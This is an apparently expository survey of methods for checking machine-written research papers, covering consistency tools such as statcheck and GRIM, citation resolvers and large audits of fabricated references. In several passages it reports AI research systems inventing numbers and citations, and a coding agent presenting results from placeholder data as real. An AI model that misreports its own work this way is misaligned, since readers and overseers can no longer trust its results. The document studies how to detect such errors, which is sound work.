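# Measuring the scientific quality of machine-written research papers: automatic checks, expert audits and independent reruns

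## What is measured, and by what kinds of check

A machine-written paper is a research manuscript whose text, and usually whose experiments, an AI system produced with little or no human editing. Most systems that write such papers work in machine learning, where a computer can run the whole experiment. Like any paper, a machine-written one should cite real sources, report numbers from runs that took place, describe the method its code implements, and reach a result worth having. Measuring scientific quality means finding out how far one paper, or a batch of them, meets each of these standards.

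### How a system writes a paper

The best-known system is The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes its four phases. First, a language model proposes ideas, each with an experiment plan, and searches a database of publications to discard ideas too close to existing work. Second, it writes and runs code. One variant modifies a template that a person supplied. The other writes the script from scratch and explores many versions as a branching tree, moving from a minimal prototype through tuning and the main experiments to ablations (runs that remove one component to see what it contributed). Third, the system fills in a blank conference template, section by section, from its notes and plots, and searches the database again over 20 rounds to find citations. Fourth, an automated reviewer scores the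 paper.

Other designs vary the order and the amount of human help. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026) examines The AI Scientist alongside CycleResearcher, which works in repeated cycles with a built-in review, and data-to-paper, which starts from a dataset. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) reports that Zochi and Carl, two systems whose papers have passed peer review, stop at three checkpoints where human experts must verify the output. At the other extreme, *FARS* (2026) describes a system that generated 166 papers, which reviewers then checked against code, logs and raw outputs. Those materials, together with the data and the reference list, are a paper's artifacts, and much of what follows depends on access to them.

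### Two results from 2025

With the organizers' consent, the developers of The AI Scientist-v2 submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be machine-written, but not which. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) report in *The AI Scientist-v2* that one paper scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and that they withdrew it before publication, as agreed in advance. People had picked the three ideas from about forty, run each several times and submitted the best manuscript for each, so one in three is not an unbiased success rate, as Luo (2026) points out in *XScientist*. The workshop was also less selective than the main conference, accepting 70% of submissions against 32%.

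At about the same time, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tried the first version of the system on a topic they chose, energy-saving recommendation algorithms. Five of twelve ideas failed because of coding errors. The other seven became manuscripts, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers. One experiment was meant to test a setting at four values, but the code used only one and never reran the standard method for comparison, which made the new method look better than it could possibly have been.

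The two results are compatible. The teams tested different versions of the system, and Beel's team used one small dataset and a language model from May 2024. More important for measurement, the workshop reviewers read manuscripts, while Beel's team also looked at the code. When Yamada and colleagues inspected the code behind their own successful paper, they found that roughly 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data, which could seriously distort the results. They also found a figure that contradicted the text. By the team's summary, the reviewers objected to thin motivation, a single architecture and narrow tasks, but did not mention the overlap.

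These figures are out of date as error rates. Lu and colleagues found that their automated reviewer's scores rose with each newer generation of language models. But the underlying problem has persisted, since a 2026 audit of 75 papers, described in a later section, still found systematic failures in four of five systems.

### Four kinds of check

A deterministic check is a program that applies a fixed rule, without an AI model, and gives the same verdict every time. Examples include looking up a publication's identifier in a database and searching the source files for every function a paper names, which is part of the audit in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026). A model judge is an AI model that judges one property of a paper, such as whether the method section matches the code. In a rerun, someone other than the author runs the paper's own code again and compares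 the results. In an expert audit, a qualified person compares the paper with its sources or artifacts.

An automatic check can be either deterministic or a model judge, and the two go wrong in different ways. A deterministic check fails every time its rule does not fit the case. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether citations were faithful to their sources, in which some of the failures were really citation formats that the program could not parse. A developer can find and fix that sort of fault, but the rule still cannot assess meaning, so it may pass a function that has the right name and is in the right file but does something else. *Making AI Scientists Auditable* warns that passing its simple checks does not replace an audit of the individual claims.

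A model judge can read for meaning, but its verdict may change between runs and may depend on irrelevant features, such as the length of an answer or its place in a list. Developers often run the judge several times and take a majority vote, which reduces random error but does not correct a misreading that the model repeats in most runs. Many tools combine fixed rules with a model judge, for instance by querying databases under a fixed rule and then asking a model about entries that almost match. A single error rate for such a tool does not show whether the errors come from the rule or the model.

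Reruns also miss some errors. They expose a number that the code does not produce, but they repeat any mistake the code contains. A rerun of the workshop paper, with its overlapping data, should return much the same accuracy. An expert could notice the overlap, though this would take hours of work. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks the available signals by strength, with formal proof checkers at the top, then executable tests and physical measurements, and with human judgment and a model's opinion in the bottom band. That ranking seems right for how firmly each signal settles a question, but it does not show which questions each can address. For example, a proof checker cannot determine whether a theorem was worth proving.

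### Precision, recall and false alarms

Suppose a batch of papers contains 1,000 references, of which 50 are fabricated. A check flags 60 references, and 40 of these are fabricated. Its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 40 out of 60, or 67%. Its recall, the share of the fabricated references that it finds, is 40 out of 50, or 80%. The other 20 flags are false alarms. They make up only 2.1% of the 950 sound references, but a third of all the flags.

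If the same check is run on a better batch, with only 10 fabricated references in 1,000, and its recall and false-alarm rate stay the same, it flags 8 fabricated references and about 21 sound ones, and precision drops to 28%. Precision therefore depends on the batch as well as the check. As the systems improve and fabricate fewer references, a growing share of the references that an unchanged check flags will be sound.

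In the evaluation of *YouRA* (2026), a research system whose developers compared it with two others, people examined 270 flags from an automated check for hallucinations (invented content) and confirmed 203 of them, or 75%. They confirmed 92 of 102 flags for invented methodology but only 32 of 62 for nonexistent citations, which one might expect to be easy to check. A raw count of the citation flags would greatly overstate the number of nonexistent citations, unless the check also missed about as many as it wrongly flagged. Measuring how many it missed, and therefore its recall, requires searching the text it did not flag.

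The human verdicts were also open to dispute. Auditors agreed on 69 of 90 items, which gives a kappa of 0.54. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.) Errors in the audit make every precision figure based on it less certain.

### One sentence, four types of claim

An invented sentence will serve as the running example:

> Following Lee (2024), we train with a cosine schedule and reach 84.2% accuracy, 2.1 points above the baseline.

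A cosine schedule is a rule for shrinking a model's learning steps during training, and the baseline is the existing method that the new one should beat. The sentence is ordinary, and it contains all four types of claim that *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes.

| Type of claim | In the example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | Lee (2024) exists and describes training with a cosine schedule | A database record of the work, and a passage in it that supports the attribution |
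| Method | The training used a cosine schedule | The code and settings of the run behind the 84.2% |
| Numerical | Accuracy was 84.2%, and the margin was 2.1 points, which puts the baseline at 82.1% | Logs or result files for both runs, and correct subtraction |
| Conclusion | The new training method is better than the baseline | The numbers and methods above, and sound reasoning from them, including a fair comparison |

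Any one of these claims can be false while the others are true. Lee (2024) may be a real paper about something else. The log may contain 84.2% for a run that kept the step size constant, so the number is right but the method claim is false. The 84.2% may also come from a run on a different dataset, which makes it misattributed, whereas a fabricated number comes from no run at all. Searching the result files for "84.2" would detect a fabricated number but not a misattributed one.

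The conclusion is the hardest part of a paper to check, because it can be wrong even when everything else in the paper is true. For example, the system may have tuned its own method for days but run the baseline only once, with default settings. Or accuracy may vary by two points with the random seed, in which case a 2.1-point lead from a single pair of runs is weak evidence that the method is better. Logs may contain the facts needed to decide whether the comparison was fair, but someone still has to make that judgment.

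Meng and colleagues chose four types that current tools can trace to evidence, and they do not present these as exhaustive. They leave out qualitative observations and theoretical properties, which are harder to check automatically.

### Five levels of claim strength

The claim types classify the statements inside a paper. Zhang and colleagues' October 2026 survey of evaluation practice across automated research separately distinguishes five levels of conclusions that an evaluation of a paper, or of the system behind it, can support. Applied to the example, the levels are roughly as follows.

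1. Surface plausibility: the sentence looks like something from a machine-learning paper.
2. Task correctness under specified evidence: the submitted model, scored on a stated test set by a stated procedure, reaches 84.2%.
3. Process-grounded competence: an evaluator has checked the records of the work against explicit criteria and can explain how the system got there, for instance that it chose the schedule on validation data and never on the test set. Merely having the logs on file is not enough.
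4. Human- or utility-calibrated performance: the evaluation connects the result to the judgments of a defined group of people, or to a practical benefit for them.
5. Scientific contribution: the work is an advance, with novelty, methods, results, interpretation and validation that meet the standards of its field.

Evidence at one level does not establish the next, because each level requires an additional observation. In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that the survey covers, 92.2% of a model's programs ran without error in one configuration, but only 32.4% solved the task, even with the best of three attempts. In 16% of the assessments of individual criteria in AstaBench, a suite that includes complete research tasks, the report appeared to meet the criterion but the code or other artifacts contradicted it.

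Reaching a higher level does not guarantee that a paper meets the lower ones either. The workshop scores reflect the judgment of three reviewers, which belongs to the fourth level, but the paper that received them had a possible data fault at the second. It is safer to treat the levels as five separate questions than as stages a paper passes in order. The survey presents them as a guide to interpretation, not a validated scale. In its classification, most evaluations test task correctness, a few reach the two levels above it, and scientific contribution is left to future work.

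### What is different about machine-written papers

Everything so far also applies to papers written by people. Three circumstances change how we assess quality when a machine writes the paper, and one of them makes assessing quality easier.

Careful prose used to be weak evidence of careful work. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints and used word statistics in the abstracts to detect help from a language model. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue among papers without detected help, and a lower chance among papers with it. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 showed the same pattern. The data end in June 2024 and are mostly about people who had assistance. Applying the finding to wholly machine-written papers is therefore an extrapolation,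 but a fairly safe one, since nobody had to put effort into polishing those papers.

The record is the easier part, because a research system can log every version of its code, every setting and every abandoned run, as Beel and colleagues note, whereas a human researcher would remember some of it and write down less. When Luo and colleagues asked a model judge to detect methodological faults in machine-written research, its accuracy was 51% from the paper alone, about chance, and 74% with the logs and code. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites 53.7% and 81.5% from a later version of that study. However, these records are not always available. Ding and colleagues found that 83% of 24 runnable systems came with public code, but only 38% with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

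The workshop paper took 15 hours and about $140 to produce, according to Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*. Conferences also have a large volume of submissions to review. Verma's *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (2026) reports that AAAI, another large AI conference, received nearly 29,000 submissions for 2026, about twice the previous year's number, and tripled its program committee to 28,000 people. ICLR 2026 had 19,525 submissions and 76,139 reviews, or about four reviews per submission. Nobody knows how many of these papers were machine-written, because conferences usually lack reliable tools for detecting them.

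If an expert audit took only five hours per paper, auditing every ICLR submission would take almost 98,000 hours. Deterministic checks and model judges can cover every submission, with the errors described above. Experts can audit a random sample in a small fraction of those hours and estimate from it the error rate in the papers they did not audit.

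## Form, completeness and internal consistency

Someone who has only the manuscript, without code or logs, can check whether it is complete and whether its statements agree with one another.

### Properties a program can count

Machine-learning papers are usually written as source files in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and compiled into a PDF. Most of the properties below can be measured from those files, but cost and time come from the system's own records.

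| Property | What it indicates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The source compiles | The files contain no fatal typesetting error | Everything about the content |
| Required sections are present | Each expected heading has text under it | Whether, say, the limitations section mentions the real limitations |
| Citations and cross-references resolve | Each citation has an entry in the reference list, and each mention of a table or figure leads to one | Whether the entry describes a real publication |
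| No placeholders remain | The text contains no "TODO", "XX.X" or template instructions | Whether the experiment ran on placeholder data |
| Figures are present | The image files exist and the text refers to them | Whether a plot shows the data that its caption describes |
| Cost and time per paper | How many papers a budget can buy | Whether any of them is worth having |

A failure in one of the first five rows is a real defect and easy to confirm. A pass means much less, because developers build these formal features into their systems. For example, The AI Scientist's blank template supplies the headings before the system has any content for them. In *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2026) return typesetting errors to the writing agent for correction and then adjust the paper to the page limit.

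Placeholder data is a more serious problem than placeholder text, and searching the manuscript for leftover template text cannot detect it. On MLR-Bench, a 2025 set of open research tasks, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code reported results from unverified synthetic or placeholder data in eight of ten tasks, according to Zhang and colleagues.

Counts are more useful for describing a system than a single paper. The numbers of ideas proposed, experiments completed and papers compiled show where a system tends to fail. They also matter for working out the cost per paper, which is of little use unless it includes failed runs. For example, if each of the twelve ideas in the trial by Beel's team had cost $10 to pursue, the total would have come to about $17 for each of the seven manuscripts, and $40 for each of the three without wrong or invented numbers.

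### Recomputing one printed number from others

In the running example, an accuracy of 84.2% is "2.1 points above the baseline". If the results table gives the baseline as 81.6%, at least one of the three numbers is wrong, and a program can detect this by subtraction. The program has to allow for rounding. Accuracies of 84.24% and 82.06% round to 84.2% and 82.1%, which differ by 2.1 points, but their actual difference is 2.18, which rounds to 2.2. A program that required an exact match would therefore flag a sentence that correctly reported 2.2.

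Psychologists built two tools on this principle long before AI systems wrote whole papers. The better known is statcheck, which searches a paper for significance tests. Each test is usually reported with a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (a number that depends on the sample size) and a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect). The first two determine the third, so statcheck recomputes the p-value and compares it with the printed one. Suppose a paper reports "t(28) = 1.90, p = .04". A statistic of 1.90 with 28 degrees of freedom gives p = .068, so something in the report is wrong. The error also changes the conclusion, because the recomputed p-value is above the conventional significance threshold of .05.

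Validation studies found that statcheck's recall is above 83% and its specificity (the share of correct results that it leaves unflagged) is above 96%, according to *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*. But statcheck can only check the results it extracts. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2016), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, found that it extracted 67.5% of the results identified in a manual search of 49 articles. Most of the results it missed were in tables or had an effect size printed between the statistic and the p-value. Statcheck also ignores adjustments to p-values, so it may flag a paper that properly corrects for running many tests and pass one that should have made the correction but did not.

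Journals now use statcheck during peer review. *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* (2024) covers more than 7,000 articles and compares two journals that adopted it with two matched journals that did not. Inconsistencies fell considerably faster at the journals that adopted it, although the journals were not randomly assigned. Statcheck is less useful for machine-written papers in machine learning, which mostly report accuracies in tables. It would find few results to check, so the absence of flags would not be evidence of consistency.

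GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means) transfers better. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) relies on the fact that whole numbers add up to a whole number. In its invented example, 28 people each answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7, and the paper reports a mean of 5.19. The test has four steps.

1. Multiply the mean by the number of people: 5.19 × 28 = 145.32.
2. Round to the nearest whole number, 145, which should be the total of all the answers.
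3. Divide again: 145 / 28 = 5.179, which rounds to 5.18.
4. Compare this with the printed mean. They differ, and the next possible total, 146, gives 5.21. No set of 28 answers has a mean of 5.19.

Accuracy is also a mean of whole numbers, with 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. If the test set in the running example has 150 items, 126 correct answers give 84.0% and 127 give 84.7%, so a single run cannot score 84.2%. The average of three runs can be 84.2%, because that is 379 correct answers out of 450. A checker therefore needs to know both the size of the test set and the number of runs.

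The test catches fewer errors as samples grow. For percentages with one decimal place, it would catch about 85% of random misprints in a sample of 150 items, 10% at 900, and none at 1,000 or more. Many machine-learning test sets have 10,000 items or more.

Brown and Heathers tested the means reported in 71 psychology articles and found at least one impossible mean in 36 of them. They requested the data behind 21 articles and received nine sets, all of which confirmed a reporting error. That is good precision, but the sample is small and includes only researchers who were willing to share their data. A current implementation, scrutiny's *GRIM* function for the programming language R, accepts both means and percentages. An impossible value proves there is an error but does not show what caused it. Crone and Green (2025), in *Tools of the data detective*, warn that anomalies alone are not enough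 to establish misconduct.

### Contradictions between text, tables and abstract

A program can easily subtract one number from another once it knows which ones to compare, but identifying them requires interpreting the text. For example, an abstract may describe the gain as "about two points" while the table lists it under "ours (cosine)". Current tools therefore use a model judge to match the numbers.

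*sciwrite-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) describes an open-source tool with 23 checks that runs on the researcher's own computer. The tool first removes typesetting commands from the text, and a vision model writes a description of each figure. A small language model then compares sections in pairs for inconsistent claims and numbers. It also checks the whole paper for narrower problems, such as numbers in the text that don't match the corresponding table, unexplained changes in sample size, and contradictions between the abstract and the body. Even the check that percentages add up to 100 relies on the model. Only three checks of the text are deterministic. They find citations without a bibliography entry, broken cross-references, and figures that the text never mentions.

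Samsonau inserted 68 errors into papers and the tool found 67, a reported recall of 98.5%. All 68 were citations without an entry or broken cross-references, so this figure does not measure the model's part of the work. In ordinary use on 27 papers, the tool produced 1,755 findings, of which 1,592 concerned the existence or details of references, leaving about six per paper for everything else. A separate model judge rated 14% of 379 findings true, 60% false and the rest uncertain. Most of the false alarms came from a reference lookup method that Samsonau has since replaced. He gives no separate error rate for comparing text with tables on real papers, so each such flag is best treated as a suggestion to check the passage.

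Zhang and colleagues describe two benchmarks of known errors that can be used to measure these checks properly. FLAWS contains 713 pairs, each consisting of a paper and an inserted error that invalidates one of the paper's claims. SPOT contains 91 errors in real manuscripts that their authors have acknowledged. Either benchmark can be used to estimate recall, but precision is harder to measure. SPOT counts any finding outside its list as a false alarm, and experts found that one such finding was a genuine error in a unit of measurement.

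### Comparing a rewritten paper with its original

Consistency checks compare a manuscript with itself. In April 2026 Miyai and colleagues introduced a test with an outside standard, in which an agent rewrites a paper whose true content is known. They reduced 51 recent papers from leading AI conferences to summaries averaging 463 words. A coding agent then wrote each full paper from its summary and the original's tables, figures, reference list and section headings, plus the code if available.

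The evaluation scores presentation and hallucination separately. For presentation, a model judge rates from 1 to 5 how fully the new version covers a list of points, usually 10 to 15, that each section of the original makes. For hallucination, a model extracts every checkable claim from the new version, classifies it as supported by the original, neutral, or contradictory, and marks contradictions as major or minor. A second model then rechecks the contradictions against the original's source files and code.

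| Writing agent | Presentation (1–5) | Major contradictions per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 3.86 | 10.4 |
| OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 | 3.59 | 3.0 |

The agent that covered the original more fully also contradicted it more than three times as often. Formal errors fell faster than factual errors. Between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code's citations of entries missing from the reference list fell from 3.5 per paper to 0.2, while its major contradictions fell only from 12.0 to 10.4. Newer models may do better on both, but counting formal errors alone would have greatly overstated the progress here.

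To test the presentation scores, three experienced conference reviewers compared 72 pairs of rewritten papers. Kendall's tau between their preferences and the scores was 0.578. Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, adjusted for ties. Without ties, 0.578 would mean that the reviewers and the scores agreed on about 79% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Each reviewer judged 24 pairs, so apparently no two reviewers judged the same pair, and their agreement with each other could not be measured.

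The researchers examined 97 contradictions that the check had flagged as major and found 96% to be genuine, which is a measure of precision. They did not measure recall, because listing every false statement in a paper would have taken too much work. The counts of 10.4 and 3.0 are therefore closer to minimums than to totals, and comparing them assumes that the check misses a similar share of contradictions for each agent.

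The method can miss invented details on points the original paper doesn't cover. If the original never names its training schedule, a rewritten paper that claims a cosine schedule contradicts nothing, and the claim can count as neutral. On 12 papers, making the summary about three times as long reduced Sonnet 4.6's major contradictions from 9.8 per paper to 2.3. The agent seems to fill gaps in its notes with plausible details, which suggests that a research system should keep full notes. Because the method needs an original, it measures how reliably an agent writes and cannot check a new paper.

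### A complete, consistent and invented paper

A paper can pass these checks even if the system that wrote it ran no experiment. Suppose the system invents accuracies of 84.2% and 82.1%, copies them correctly into the abstract, table and discussion, and states that the test set has 10,000 items. The paper compiles, has every section and gives the correct difference between the accuracies. GRIM cannot rule out either accuracy, because any percentage with one decimal place is possible with 10,000 items. If the paper needs a significance test, the system can calculate the p-value from an invented test statistic, and statcheck will pass it. The paper also contains no contradiction for a tool like sciwrite-lint to find.

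The system can also run these checks itself and revise until they flag nothing, as Samsonau recommends to AI writing agents. This is good advice for honest papers, but the same process removes accidental inconsistencies from invented ones just as well.

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, point out that statcheck and GRIM test only whether the reported numbers are coherent. To show that a run produced a number, a checker needs the run's logs or result files. AstaBench, whose graders check the report against the artifacts, includes a control that executes nothing but writes as if it had. The control earned credit for some individual steps but completed no tasks.

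### Detecting invented tables from the text

Invented numbers may still look different from measured ones. *TAB-AUDIT* (Huang, Peng and Qu, 2026) compared 976 language-processing papers that GPT-4o wrote, with result tables but no experiments, with 1,012 recent human-written papers on similar topics. Its detector compares how well a language model predicts a table's digits with how well it predicts the headings and labels, since labels should be easier to imitate than results. It also uses the table's shape and patterns in the numbers. In GPT-4o's tables, 42% of columns rose or fell steadily from top to bottom, compared with 19% in the human-written papers.

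In random pairs of one invented and one human paper, the detector scored the invented paper as more suspicious 98.7% of the time. With a threshold set to flag about 5% of human papers, it found 93% of the invented ones. On papers from the newer GPT-5.2, its pairwise accuracy fell to 88.3%, and it found 22% of the invented papers. Three doctoral students who judged 50 isolated tables scored 66% on the pairwise measure, little better than the 50% expected by chance.

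The results for each feature help explain the drop. On the GPT-4o papers, table shape alone reached 96.3%, while the mismatch between digits and labels reached only 64% to 79%, depending on the model that measured it. Much of the detector's success therefore seems to come from how GPT-4o lays out tables, which would change with a different model or template. If GPT-5.2 had invented 100 papers in a batch of 1,000, the detector would flag about 22 of them along with 49 genuine papers, a precision of 31%. Huang and colleagues recommend the detector only for choosing which papers to examine by hand.

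The study also compared only invented papers written by a machine with genuine papers written by people. It included no papers in which an AI system reported experiments it had really run, which is the most important comparison for machine-written papers, so nobody knows how often the detector would flag those.

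## Whether citations are real and support the text

Tracing a paper's numbers to a run requires the logs, but anyone can look up its references because public databases list most published research. Citation existence is whether the cited work is a real publication with the stated details. Citation support, also called citation faithfulness, is whether that work says what the citing sentence attributes to it. A program can check existence in most cases by looking up the work, but a person or a model has to read the work to judge support.

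### How a program looks up a reference

A resolver is a program that matches each entry in a reference list to a publication record, usually by querying several free services. Crossref holds the details that publishers register along with a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code for a publication. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar also index works without a DOI, and arXiv is a large preprint repository that assigns its own identifiers. The steps below mostly follow the procedure in İlter's *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), which covered 9,281 references.

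1. Parse the entry into title, authors, venue, year and identifiers.
2. Look up the identifiers. For a DOI, ask the DOI system whether the code exists and which title belongs to it. For an arXiv number, retrieve the latest title and the original one, because authors sometimes rename a preprint.
3. Compare the titles. İlter accepts a match at 85% similarity or more, based on the number of single-character changes that turn one title into the other. Between 50% and 85% is a partial match.
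4. If no identifier confirms the entry, search Crossref, OpenAlex or Semantic Scholar by title and compare again.
5. Compare the authors, venue and year, ignoring harmless differences such as initials and abbreviated conference names.
6. Settle the near-misses, with a model judge or by hand.
7. Record the outcome, keeping "not found" separate from "not checked".

Title similarity cannot decide every case. The main titles of two real papers, "Attention Is All You Need" and "Attention Is Not All You Need", differ by four characters, so they are at least 86% similar. Comparing the authors tells the two papers apart.

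*MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) cites an evaluation of reference entries across 931 papers in which the DOI was consistently the field with the most errors. A DOI that leads nowhere is therefore a reason to search by title, and only weak evidence that the work is fabricated. A correct DOI may still lead to a paper that its journal has retracted. Samsonau's tool looks up each DOI in a database of about 60,000 retractions and flags entries whose DOI and arXiv number lead to two different papers.

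To handle near-misses, Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, built CiteTracer, a resolver that labels each reference real, hallucinated or potential. The "potential" label covers references that a person should check, such as an author listed as Kate instead of Katherine, a blog post, or a page range that no database records. Fixed rules accept an entry if every field matches. Otherwise a model examines the differences and passes the entry to one of three specialized judges. When the team replaced these with a single general judge, the F1 score for the "potential" class (a combined measure of precision and recall) fell from 95.8 to 20.8. A model that has to choose between real and fake without clear criteria for doubtful cases apparently labels most of them one or the other.

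Databases limit how many queries a program may send, and a refused query can look like an empty result. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) at first counted such refusals as missing records, which overstated fabrication more than tenfold.

### Two large audits of published references

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from the preprint repositories arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science), and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. The team searched for each title in an index built from OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar and matched 95.1% of references. A language model then removed entries that were not academic works and repaired badly parsed titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. A Google Scholar search settled some of these.

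Formatting faults and gaps in the databases left some references unmatched long before AI systems could write them. The team therefore measured how far the unmatched share had risen above its level before late 2022 and attributed the excess to fabrication, without labelling individual references as fabricated. In August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN. Extending the trend to December gives an estimate of 146,932 fabricated references in 2025 across the four collections.

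Zhao's team calls this estimate conservative because the check looks only at titles, so a real title with invented authors passes. The estimate could still be too high if ordinary mismatches became more common after 2022, for example because authors cited more works that the databases had not yet indexed. But the excess was larger in fields and papers whose abstracts had more signs of AI writing, which supports the team's interpretation.

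The fabricated references were spread thinly across papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with half or more unmatched grew by only 0.1 points. The team also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to journal publication and estimated that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained in the published versions.

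In May 2026 *The Lancet* published *Fabricated citations*, a research letter by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues. Topaz started the study after a journal editor found a chatbot-fabricated reference in a commentary Topaz had written. The team examined 2,471,758 open-access papers from January 2023 to February 2026, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026). These papers contained 125.6 million references, and the team checked the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier. They judged 4,046 of these likely to be fabricated, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 had such a reference in 2023, one in 458 in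 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

In a Chinese newspaper interview, 林's *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (2026), Topaz called false alarms the hardest technical problem. With so many references, even a tiny false-alarm rate produces many false warnings. He said that independent human checks put the system's accuracy at 91%, and that 98.4% of the affected papers had received neither a correction nor a retraction. Practical Neurology notes that the validation estimated precision but not recall, so nobody knows how many fabricated references the system missed.

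The two audits' estimates differ by a factor of nearly twenty. Topaz's audit in the Lancet gives a rate of 56.9 fabricated references per 10,000 papers for early 2026, or about 0.014% of references at an average of 39 checked per paper. Zhao's team estimated 0.27% for PubMed Central several months earlier. Much of the gap probably arises because the Lancet audit excluded references without a PubMed identifier. A fabricated work has no PubMed record, so a reference to it could enter the audit only with a made-up identifier or one that belongs to another paper. The Lancet figures are therefore better evidence of how the rate is changing than of how high it is.

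Both audits mostly cover papers that people wrote or edited, so neither rate applies directly to machine-written papers. Zhao's team cites experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which language models fabricated between 19.9% and 91.4% of their references, depending on the model and the year. A research system that copies its references from a database avoids most of this problem. A later section gives the results on references from the 2026 audit of 75 papers.

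### A 17% rate that came from the detector

In January 2026 İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 recent survey papers on language models led to no digital object, which he interpreted as evidence of widespread fabrication. After a reader asked how this figure fitted the paper's own breakdown of failures, İlter re-examined his program and, in November, withdrew the result in a new version of the paper.

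The original program read references from the text of PDF files, where spaces between words often disappear. A DOI followed by "URL" and a web address became one long string. The program looked up the whole string in the DOI system, found no match, and classified the citation as a hallucinated identifier. Of the 154 citations it classified as broken links, 116 had extra text attached in this way and 33 had a DOI that was cut short. The program also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers.

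İlter traced all 939 supposed phantom references back to the papers' source files and found that none was a fabricated reference. He matched 731 of them to a reference, and an automatic check located the cited work for 652 of those. The 208 he couldn't match were probably fragments of tables and captions.

For the new version, İlter took the references from the LaTeX source files and reviewed 326 unresolved or doubtful ones by hand. Of the 9,012 references he could check, 13 were fabricated, or 0.14% (95% interval 0.08% to 0.25%). Eleven of these were in two papers, where they made up about 2% of the references. This is consistent with Zhao's team's finding that fabricated references are spread thinly across papers.

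Nine of the 13 were what İlter calls chimeric references, which combine parts of real publications into one that does not exist. One had the correct arXiv number of Self-Refine, a real 2023 paper, but invented authors and a title that ended in "with GPT-4". Looking up the number would seem to confirm the reference. Before the manual review, the new program had flagged 49 references as possible fabrications, but only 5 were fabricated. It had classified the other 8 fabrications as partial matches because their titles resembled those of real works. Its precision was therefore 10% and its recall 38%, even with clean input.

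The corrected rate has weaknesses too. İlter compared authors only for references that the first pass had not verified, so a real title with invented authors could have passed unnoticed. He prepared the verdicts with an AI assistant, and no one else checked them independently. These problems could change the 0.14% somewhat, but they are very unlikely to bring it near 17%.

### When most flags are wrong

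A detector's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, falls when fabricated references are rare. If 10 of 1,000 references are fabricated, a detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the real ones raises about 29 flags, of which only about 32% are correct.

In general, if p is the share of references that are fabricated, r the detector's recall and f its false-alarm rate, then

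precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

At İlter's rate of 0.14%, the precision of the same detector would be about 6%.

Developers usually test detectors on sets with a much higher share of fabricated references, which makes precision look better. Li's team tested CiteTracer on 2,450 real references, some altered and others left intact. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a similar test and added 3,356 references from real manuscripts. They used these added references to compare their own detector with GPTZero, a commercial product. The last column below applies the formula to their results.

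| Detector and test | Fabricated in test | Recall | False alarms | Precision in test | Precision if 1% are fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteTracer, source files | 47% | 99.8% | 3.3% | 97% | 23% |
| CiteTracer, PDF files | 47% | 99.8% | 6.8% | 94% | 13% |
| CiteAudit's detector, real manuscripts | 14% | 95.1% | 5.2% | 75% | 16% |
| GPTZero, real manuscripts | 14% | 72.4% | 47.0% | 20% | 1.5% |

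The last column is only a rough guide. Both teams count a real work with a wrong year or author as fabricated, while İlter would call that a metadata error, so a 1% rate by their definition would be lower by his. The real references in CiteTracer's test also include deliberately abbreviated ones, which may cause extra false alarms. Even so, reading PDFs instead of source files doubled CiteTracer's false-alarm rate, and the same problem with PDFs produced İlter's 17%.

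Artificial test sets can also hide false alarms entirely. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 real references in CiteAudit's generated test, but it flagged 1,379 of the 2,889 real references in the test drawn from actual manuscripts. The two tests clearly disagreed for this model, although Shi's team considers them strongly consistent.

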